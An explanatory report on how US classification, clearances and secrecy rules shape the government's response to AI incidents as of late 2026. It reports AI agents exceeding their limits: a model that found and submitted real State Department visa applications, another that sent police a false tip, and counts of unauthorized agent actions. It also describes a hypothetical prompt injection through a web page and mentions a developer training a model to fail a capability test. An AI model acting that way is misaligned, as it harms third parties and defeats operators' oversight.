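# Classification and secrecy when intelligence agencies lead the response to AI incidents

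## What is classified information, and who may see it?

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed, and that only authorized people may see. The marking matters when an intelligence agency leads the response to an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence has led the response since October 2026. To see how the current rules apply, suppose that a company's AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, starts copying files to a server that nobody at the company recognizes. The engineers can see what the agent is doing but not why. An intelligence agency knows why, because it has been reading the messages of a foreign group that hid instructions on a web page the agent visits. If the agency told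 the engineers about the page, they could block it. But if that information leaked, the group would learn that someone reads its messages, so the agency has classified it, and none of the engineers has a security clearance.

### The order and its three levels

US classification rests almost entirely on presidential order, with nuclear weapons information the main exception (Lauren Harper, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). The current order is Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, told agencies in March 2026 that this order governs classified information (ISOO, 2026). The federal rule for contractors still relied on it as of July 20, 2026 (eCFR, *Classification*).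 No order appears to have replaced it by late November.

An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to do so. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight listed categories. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Several categories could cover facts about an AI incident, including the categories for intelligence sources and methods (the people, access and techniques an agency uses to obtain information) and for vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure relating to national security.

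The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. Nobody may classify information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, to restrain competition, or to spare a person, organization or agency embarrassment. An agency that mishandles its response to an AI incident therefore cannot lawfully classify its mistakes just because they are mistakes, though it may classify an intelligence source that a full account would expose.

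Most classified documents never go through that test. An analyst who summarizes or paraphrases a classified report carries its markings into the new document, a practice called derivative classification. Harper gives the last government-wide counts, for 2017: 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 to one. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because the agencies' data were so poor that ISOO has published no such counts since. During an incident, a single secret intercept can lead to markings on every briefing, timeline and technical note that draws on it. Writers are supposed to confine the secret part to an addendum, or prepare an unclassified version, "whenever practicable".

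Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, complained in a memo of October 5, 2026 that the department's outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications, "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He was arguing for an AI-aided classification tool and writing about the Pentagon, so his memo does not show how intelligence agencies handle incident reports.

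### Clearance, need-to-know and the originator

A person may have access to classified information if they meet three conditions. First, an agency must have found them eligible, normally after a background investigation. This finding is the security clearance. Second, they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Third, they must have a need-to-know, which the White House order defines as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires specific classified information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function".

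That definition is awkward for a software company. An official, rather than the engineer, decides whether she needs a fact. It's easy to argue that repairing a company's own product is a governmental function when the company and an agency are working on the problem together, but much harder when the company is simply fixing its software. Agencies must also establish a need for access before they start the clearance process, so a developer can't have its whole safety team cleared just in case.

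A Top Secret clearance doesn't give its holder access to all Top Secret information. A few senior officials may create a special access program, often called a compartment, when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal rules seem too weak. The program sets stricter conditions for access and keeps the number of readers reasonably small. For intelligence sources and methods, the power to create one belongs to the Director of National Intelligence. An engineer or an official at another agency may therefore hold the right clearance but lack access to the compartment.

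By default, an agency that receives a classified report may pass it on without asking the agency that classified it (the originator), provided the new recipients meet the conditions for access. These recipients can include state and local governments and private companies that form part of the country's critical infrastructure. But the originator can mark the report as requiring its prior authorization. If the report contains information needed to resolve an AI incident, the agency holding it must then get that authorization before telling even a cleared employee of the affected company. US officials must presume that unauthorized disclosure of information from a foreign government causes damage, and must protect the information at least as strictly as that government requires.

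The order lets an agency head declassify information in the public interest and lets an agency share it with an uncleared person in an emergency, but the government decides in both cases. Only people who already hold the information may challenge its classification, so an engineer who has never seen a classified incident report can't challenge it. Under the contractor rule in the eCFR, a company that gets no written answer within 60 days asks the agency overseeing its security for help. After 120 days without a response, it may appeal to an interagency panel. The company must protect the information throughout, which is a long time if an AI agent is loose on a network.

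### Controlled unclassified information

A great deal of government information is neither classified nor public. Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026) defines controlled unclassified information, or CUI, as unclassified information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that requires safeguarding or limits on distribution. A separate order, Executive Order 13556, governs it. Readers of CUI need no clearance, only a lawful government purpose for having it. An agency could therefore send the engineers in the example a CUI report the same afternoon, but not a Secret one.

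Contractors often find it hard to tell what counts as CUI. On September 2, 2026, ISOO instructed agencies to give them specific guidance in every contract that requires access to CUI, including a way to contest the CUI label.

ISOO reminded agency staff in March that they may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that connects to the internet or to other infrastructure outside the agency's control. So an analyst with a classified clue and millions of lines of logs can't paste the clue into a commercial chatbot and ask it to search the logs.

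### What happens to a company's own data

The government must own, produce or control information before classifying it, and this requirement protects private companies more than is commonly realized. *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, an older handbook chapter that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, discusses an earlier order with the same wording. It gives a practical reason for the requirement, which is that classifying information the government cannot control will not stop it from spreading. The chapter also reproduces 1986 Pentagon guidance on private research. Under that guidance, officials could not classify the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the product incorporated or revealed classified information that the developer had already seen.

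The government can't classify the misbehaving agent's logs, for example, even if they would be useful to a foreign spy, because the company made them on its own machines and for its own purposes. The classification rules don't stop the engineers from reading, sharing or publishing them.

The answer changes if the company made the logs for the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov. Logs from an agent on one of those networks would be information produced for the government and would very likely contain classified material, even though the same model's logs at a bank could be unclassified.

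Companies with classified contracts also have a duty that other companies don't. If such a company creates something outside a classified contract and believes it should be classified, the company must protect it accordingly and submit it to the interested agency, which has 30 days to decide. Under the contractor rule, the material can be classified only if it incorporates classified information to which the contractor had prior access, and if the government owns the material at least in part, had it produced, or controls it.

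If the company sends an agency a copy of its ordinary commercial logs, the law is less clear about whether the agency can classify that copy. The agency controls the copy in the everyday sense, but the order does not define "control". The old Pentagon guidance suggests that possession is not enough. NASA's practice suggests otherwise, since under a 1979 regulation, proprietary information that companies make available to NASA can be examined for classification. Yet where the material is outside its jurisdiction, NASA (1979) can only tell the company to protect it as though it were classified while another part of the government gives an opinion. The most likely reading is that an agency may be able to classify its own copy, if the contents meet the other conditions, but that this does not affect the company's original, which its engineers should still be able to use.

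The agency's analysis of the copy is a much easier case. Government analysts wrote it, so the government can classify it if it meets the other tests. If the analysts matched the logs against an intercepted message, the marking on the intercept carries over to the analysis. The engineers end up with a complete record of what the agent did, but they cannot read the analysis that explains why.

An agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. For example, if five developers each handed over a log and the logs together revealed which foreign group was behind all five intrusions, the agency could classify the set. Each developer would still be free to read its own log.

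Briefing a cleared employee also has drawbacks. Contractor staff who paraphrase or restate classified information must give the new document the same classification marking, so a memo telling colleagues which web page to block, and why, could itself be Secret. Even if the information leaks to the newspapers, contractors must keep protecting it until the government formally tells them otherwise.

Secrecy is not always worth the trouble. The FAS chapter advises classifiers to ask whether adversaries already know the information, or could get it by a simple experiment or by taking apart a product on sale. On those grounds, a flaw that any customer of a public AI model can trigger is a poor candidate for classification, though the fact that an agency is watching someone exploit it is a good one.

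Two statutes apply to more privately generated information than the executive order does. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, broadly information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, and the Department of Energy may classify such data even when a private party generated it. If a commercial model worked out details of a nuclear weapon design, the record of that session could be subject to classification even if the model had received no government secrets. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on an invention described in a patent application. This could affect a developer trying to patent a new security technique, but it would rarely matter for incident logs.

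### Other reasons nobody will say

An engineer who asks what happened may be refused an answer for some reason other than classification. In that case, declassifying a report or giving her a security clearance would not help.

Companies keep secrets such as source code, customer data and unrepaired flaws, and officials who receive this material must often keep it secret too. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business secrets without legal authority. An Army purchasing rule, *Prohibitions*, bars staff from disclosing proprietary data from an unsolicited proposal for any purpose except evaluating the proposal. So if an agency found the same fault in two rival developers' models, it could have to ask the first developer before showing its logs to the second, even if the logs were unclassified. A document can be both proprietary and classified, since a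 contractor may mark its material proprietary while the government decides whether to classify it.

Criminal investigations have secrecy rules that are separate from classification. Federal rules forbid prosecutors and grand jurors to disclose what happens before a grand jury, and a court can order an online service provider not to tell anyone about a warrant for a user's records. If the FBI were investigating whoever misused an AI agent, the facts might stay sealed even if nobody claimed that releasing them would harm national security. A judge or prosecutor usually decides when this secrecy ends, and an intelligence agency would not end it by declassifying its own report.

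Everyone with access to classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government, but the more common kind is a private contract between a company and its employees, outside testers or customers. The private contract binds only those who signed it, and the company can release them with a letter. Contractors also face related pressure from an order reported in November 2026. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the order makes the White House a gatekeeper between contractors and Congress and lets agencies suspend or debar companies that fail to comply. Companies can lose government business under the order whether or not the information is marked classified.

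More than one of these restraints can apply to the same information. Under the contractor rule, declassification is expressly not an approval for public disclosure, so an agency might declassify its analysis of the misbehaving agent and still have to withhold part of it from the people who asked because of the company's customer data, a sealed warrant or a tester's contract.

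## Who leads the US response to AI incidents, and what is kept secret?

No single agency runs the US response to AI incidents. A White House task force led by the Director of National Intelligence makes policy and presses companies to report. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) appear to keep their existing roles in hacking cases. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the main say over which AI models have cyber capabilities strong enough that the government wants to examine them before release. The government has published some of these arrangements in full and disclosed almost nothing about others, but as of December 2026 only one is known to be classified.

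### The inherited roles for cyber incidents

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, gives three federal bodies separate jobs in a cyber incident. The FBI leads threat response, which means investigating the crime and identifying who did it. CISA leads asset response, which means helping the victim repair its systems and warning others at risk. It took over this job from an older part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means telling the other two what the intelligence agencies know about the attacker.

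In the example of the misbehaving agent, the FBI would look for the people who hid instructions on the web page. CISA would help the company regain control of the agent and warn other companies whose agents visit the page. Both would rely on the intelligence director's office to tell them what the intercepted messages revealed. The intelligence office therefore has a supporting role in which it holds the secret, while other officials deal with the engineers.

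The directive is probably still in force. A presidential directive normally stays in effect until a president revokes or replaces it. Executive Order 14409, this year's main order on AI security, does neither, and press accounts of the new task force don't mention a replacement. This is an inference without official confirmation, and an unpublished directive could have changed the arrangement.

Even if the directive is in force, it covers only AI incidents that happen on computer networks and threaten systems or the information in them. An agent that breaks into another company's servers clearly qualifies. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment from an account it was allowed to use is a harder case, because nobody attacked a computer.

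### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order never uses the word "incident". Most of it covers steps to take before one occurs, such as identifying models that could be dangerous and fixing software flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. The provision closest to incident response directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

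Section 3 requires the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, a term the order doesn't otherwise define. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. It's not entirely clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both roles.

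The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn how its model scored. But if the assessment is classified, the company's employees would need clearances to read it, unless the agency wrote an unclassified version.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and then give the government access to it. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", the outside organizations that receive it early. People often describe this inaccurately as 30 days' access before public release. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners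 together. Confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property rules apply to the government's access, so some of the secrecy protects the company's model rather than the government's tests.

Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. But the administration has not relied on voluntary cooperation alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

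The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). As of September 10, the White House still had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

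The NSA has a key role in the resulting test program. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If an agent built on a tested model broke into a hospital network, the test results might show whether the model could have done this alone or probably had human help. But the results come from a classified process, and the hospital's technicians are unlikely to have clearances.

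The order also creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury Department. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to join it. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and help distribute patches in order of urgency. Distributing patches this way could be a useful way around classification, because a hospital can install a patch without learning who was exploiting the flaw or how the government found out.

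The Treasury had until July 2 to form the clearinghouse. A week after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) still described it as a plan and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. CRS also warned that federal systems holding model details and threat data in one place could become targets.

### Should the threshold be secret?

Merve Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, criticized the arrangement two weeks after the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Hickok argued that participating companies would presumably learn their own scores while the public learned nothing. Developers' own staff might not know the results if they lacked clearances, and many of the security professionals who protect power companies and banks would not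 know them either. Smaller AI companies and academic researchers would have no way to know what the threshold is, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently.

Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and courts or outside experts can eventually review the records. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok complains that it also leaves no way to get the criteria through freedom of information requests. The order doesn't mention such requests, but the Freedom of Information Act already exempts properly classified records, so the effect is much the same. She expects the secrecy to spread, because the administration reportedly asked the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its model assessments.

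Hickok herself states the main argument for secrecy. If the government published its benchmark, adversaries could work out which exploits it can't detect and concentrate on those. A second reason, which she doesn't give, is that a developer with the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the designation.

Both are good reasons to hide the test questions and detailed results, but much weaker reasons to hide everything else. The government could describe the kinds of capability that count, state how many models it has designated, and explain how a developer can dispute a result, without telling an adversary which exploits escape detection. Neither reason justifies keeping the voluntary framework unpublished, because it is supposed to set out procedures for companies, not the contents of a test.

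The Federation of American Scientists worries that if the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. As a compromise, it proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the standards, while the government keeps the final decision. These centers already work on classified projects and, unlike commercial evaluators, don't depend on money from the developers. There are currently no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish them.

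This would reduce the risk of technical error but take some extra time, which matters when the whole access period lasts at most 30 days. It would do little to address Hickok's other complaint, because the public would still have to take the result on trust.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an AI task force on October 4 called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred term for AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *Trump Taps Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.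 Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the task force, but this does not put intelligence agencies in charge of every response. Only one of the group's four leaders runs an intelligence office, and its job is to coordinate federal policy and advise the president. No published account describes it as responsible for the FBI's investigations or CISA's work with victims. As intelligence director, however, Clayton controls the compartments that protect sources and methods, so he could do more than most officials to release or withhold a useful fact.

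The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around February 12, 2027. The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and what the announcement calls "model control and accountability". The charter calls for addressing AI threats without stifling innovation through too much regulation, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

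In the task force's first case, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a visa application. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website, and it submitted 20 incomplete applications during testing between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

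The task force responded by telling AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The October 15 meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so for now the demand rests on political pressure. Two days later, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). Companies may already be legally required to report some incidents, including under state laws.

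None of these accounts defines "immediately." In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which Anthropic noticed in late September and reported to the department in early October. The report came days after Anthropic discovered the incident but more than ten weeks after the model acted, so whether it was prompt depends on when the clock starts. As far as the public accounts show, government secrecy played no part in the delay, which happened because Anthropic hadn't noticed what its model had done.

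Michael is responsible for designing the reporting process, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said in broad terms on My View with Lara Trump that companies and agencies should be able to identify harms and coordinate their responses. Neither Clayton nor the published accounts of Michael's assignment specify who will receive the reports, who else may read them, or what the government must send back.

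On December 3, task force members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement from late September. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have independent board committees meet by the same date to review their compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) adds that they plan to coordinate this work through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Neither article mentions the incident-reporting process.

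The White House statement on the meeting repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. The press accounts give this conclusion without the analysis behind it. A bank could find the conclusion somewhat reassuring but could not use it to check its own systems.

### The key practices of October 2026

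The most detailed public guidance on AI incidents came out on October 16, the day after the task force's first meeting. NIST's AI testing center CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and CISA wrote it together. It lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, sets out the guidance's definitions and recommendations.

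A control incident is an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas an ordinary cyber incident is one that targets a computer system or its information. The two can overlap, as when a rogue agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent can also cause a control incident by contacting outsiders, making a payment, or moving physical equipment without its operator's permission. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

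"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Actions that result from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, count as instructed. The running example isn't a control incident because the foreign group told the agent to copy the files.

The engineers may not know that at first. They see an agent copying files that nobody at the company asked it to copy, which looks exactly like a control incident. Unless they find the hidden text in their own records, the only proof that somebody planted it may be in a classified intercept. The company could report the event under the wrong label in good faith and look for a fault in the model's training when it should be blocking a web page.

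The guidance asks developers to keep the evidence needed to sort this out:

- the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and saved copies from earlier in its training
- the software environment in which the agent was running, with its network logs
- time-stamped records, protected from tampering, that let investigators reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down
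- actions the agent attempted but the system rejected

Humans should verify the important facts, and investigators should cross-check them with AI models from a different family than the one under investigation. Investigators should also look for similar behavior in related agents. Operators should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, and confirm that their controls work before restarting. One suggested test is to replay the incident and see whether the new controls would have caught it. All of this evidence belongs to the developer, and collecting it requires no security clearance.

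Under the guidance, developers should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those victims' responders. They should also meet any legal duty to report to CISA and law enforcement. The guidance then asks them to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the last practice as sharing details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The National Law Review describes it more narrowly, as sharing when and where required.

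According to the lawyers' summary, the practices set out what companies should do but place no corresponding duties on the agencies. A developer that reports a near-miss to the NSA has no assurance that the agency will say whether it has seen the same thing elsewhere.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga makes a related complaint. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. The organizations affected included a government health portal in Australia, and none of them was training or evaluating the agent involved. He argues that NIST's guidance does little for them and that its definition leaves out prompt injection attacks.

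His company sells security services to businesses like these, so he has a financial interest in the answer, and he understates what the document covers. It includes a request that developers notify victims and give them transcripts, but no guidance for victims who aren't notified. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

Michael's reporting process will cover more than the key practices do. Hoefer points out that the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while the guidance focuses on agents that cross a boundary on their own. An event could fall under either scheme or both, depending on its cause, which the company hasn't yet established.

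### What is public, classified or undisclosed

Much of what the government has withheld is not known to be classified. This matters because an official can publish an unclassified framework without a declassification decision, and a company's staff can read it without security clearances.

| Element | Public | Known to be classified | Undisclosed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 41 | The jobs of the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office | Nothing known | How the jobs apply when an AI incident isn't a cyber incident |
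| Benchmark for covered frontier models | That it exists, and who has the main say | The benchmarking process, apparently including the threshold | Which models have qualified |
| Access before release | The outline in the order, including the 30-day limit | Nothing known | The finished framework, as of September 10, and the companies taking part, as of late August |
| Treasury clearinghouse | Its purpose and the agencies involved | Nothing known | Its funding, and how it would handle a flaw known only from intelligence |
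| Super Intelligence Force | Its leaders, its deadline and the subjects of the science advisers' report | Nothing known | The incident-reporting process |
| White House accord | The companies' deadlines for controls and audits | Nothing known | How much of the auditors' findings anyone else will see |
| Key practices | The whole document | Nothing | What the agencies will do with the reports they receive |

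The task force could have a classified annex or receive classified briefings even though none are publicly known, because the government sometimes classifies the existence of a document as well as its contents. It very likely does receive such briefings, because an intelligence director chairs it.

### Will incident reports be classified?

Published accounts of the executive order, the task force's plans and the key practices don't specify whether the government will classify companies' incident reports. The process Michael is designing could settle the question, but public descriptions of it so far cover only its purpose.

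The government probably couldn't classify everything, because a company's own records normally stay outside the classification rules. Agencies could still classify the analysis they add, so the most likely result is mostly unclassified company reports alongside some classified government analysis.

Reports could also stay secret because companies may fear lawsuits. Hoefer observes that a candid report may explain what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details would help other developers prevent the same failure, but would be just as useful to somebody suing the company. Companies may therefore ask for confidentiality as a condition of reporting early, even when no intelligence is involved.

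The choice of computer network may matter as much as any formal decision about secrecy. If companies send their reports to an unclassified system at CISA or CAISI, civilian staff can read them at once and pass on warnings. If the government gathers the reports on a classified network, intelligence analysts can compare them with intercepts, but someone must review each useful detail before releasing it, even when it came from an unclassified report. NIST is planning a study of how organizations should share information about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and the study will have to account for whichever system Michael chooses.

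## What does secrecy protect during an incident?

Secrecy during an incident protects the sources and methods responders use to gather information, and it hides weaknesses they have not yet fixed. A source may need protection for years because an agency may take that long to replace it, whereas a software flaw may need hiding for only days, until users can install a fix. No public AI incident tests these arguments well, so the evidence here comes from ordinary cybersecurity cases, although in one of them researchers used an AI model to find the flaw.

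### Sources and foreign partners

In the example of the misbehaving agent, suppose the intelligence agency tells the engineers which web page to block. When they block it, the foreign group notices that its instructions no longer work. The group might assume that the engineers found the page in their own logs. But if the company also blocks a second page that no agent has visited yet, the group can conclude that somebody tipped the company off, and it will probably change how it communicates. The agency then loses every later message, perhaps including the plan for the next attack. If the agency's source is a person, exposure can mean prison or death. The White House order normally requires classification to end within 25 years, but it makes an exception for information that would reveal a human source.

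Such losses rarely become public, because an agency that complains of losing a source confirms that it had one. A partial exception involves hacking tools stolen from the NSA, some of which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in August 2016. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, quotes an anonymous former senior official who said, without giving details, that the tools' intelligence value was by then "degraded". The case shows that exposure can damage a method, but because the tools were stolen, it doesn't show that a carefully written warning would do the same.

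A foreign intelligence service that shares an intercept with the United States takes the same risk but can't control what US officials disclose. If they reveal too much, the partner loses its source and may then share less intelligence, or share it later and in vaguer terms. The damage could last for years and is nearly impossible to measure, because US officials don't know about the reports a partner decides not to send.

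### Watching an intruder

Operational security means keeping an adversary from learning what responders know, are doing or plan to do. It matters most when responders have found an intruder who hasn't noticed them. Intruders often set up several ways back into a network. Closing only one can alert the intruder, who can then return through another, delete evidence, or do the planned damage early. Responders therefore sometimes watch without acting until they have found every way in, then close them all at once, though the intruder can keep stealing in the meantime. This usually justifies days or weeks of secrecy, not years.

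Publishing indicators, the technical signs of an intrusion that defenders can search for, also reveals what the defenders have missed. An intruder who runs six servers and sees four of them in a public warning can infer that the other two are probably undetected. The same reasoning supports keeping the government's AI benchmark classified, since publishing it could reveal what it fails to test. The harm from revealing a gap lasts until the defenders can detect what they were missing, which may take much longer than evicting one intruder.

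Revealing a successful detection can also help attackers. In October 2026 Amazon announced that one of its decoy servers had recorded an early attempt to exploit a flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites. It did so even though whoever made the attempt could check their own records, work out which target was the decoy, and avoid it in future.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites use PHP. Researchers at the security company Calif began searching it for flaws with OpenAI's tools on July 30, 2026, and by August 11 they had found one that attackers could exploit, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws, either of which could let an outsider take over a server without a password. The fixes took about two months because they required major changes to PHP's core engine.

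The people involved kept the flaws secret under an embargo, a private agreement to say nothing until a set date. They brought in CISA and the Super Intelligence Force, as MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* recounts, but no published account suggests that anybody classified the flaws. The embargo then fell apart over four days. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's account of the leak, and Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's findings. Together they give this sequence, in Coordinated Universal Time:

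- **October 17:** Somebody tried to exploit one of the flaws on Amazon's decoy server. Amazon doesn't know how they learned of it.
- **October 20, about 15:00:** The flaws' identification numbers began to spread online, without technical details.
- **October 20, 19:30:** PHP's developers moved the release of the patch forward a day, to October 21.
- **October 20, about 20:00:** Calif accidentally published a video of a working exploit. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
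- **October 21, about 02:00:** The earliest of several demonstration exploits that Amazon found that day appeared.
- **October 21, 07:41:** Chainguard, a software security company that had received the patch early, published repaired software more than six hours ahead of schedule.
- **October 21, 14:00:** PHP's developers released the patch.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the 10 hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours afterward, and then millions. Although these were only attempts, the increase shows why the developers wanted a patch ready before the announcement. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* calls the patch's public release "a kind of road map for hackers", who can work backward from the repair to the flaw. Secrecy could only be temporary, but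 it could ensure that website owners had a patch to install when attackers learned of the flaws.

How much harm the leak did is disputed. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of coordination and giving attackers repaired software to analyze before most users could get it. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologized but later said he had published early because attackers were already exploiting the flaw, which others dispute. The demonstration exploit from 02:00 appeared more than five hours before Chainguard's release, so Chainguard can't have started the race, though it may have made it worse. In the first hours there was no sign of major damage from attacks. The visible harm was disruption, with governments and hospitals in Europe taking websites offline and the Federal Reserve Bank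 of St. Louis shutting its public economic database.

Embargoes are also getting harder to keep. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online store and learned that ten people had reported it before him in six weeks. He later used a language model to turn a published patch into a working exploit in half an hour. In another case he cites, a researcher negotiated a five-day embargo for a flaw in Linux, but other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw broke the embargo within hours. An agency that classifies a flaw can't assume that nobody else knows about it.

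Most flaws don't need an embargo like the one for PHP. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But attackers targeted one flaw, which an AI agent had found in remote-access software, within four days of its disclosure. The case for secrecy is strongest for serious flaws in widely used software, and it holds only while somebody is working on a repair.

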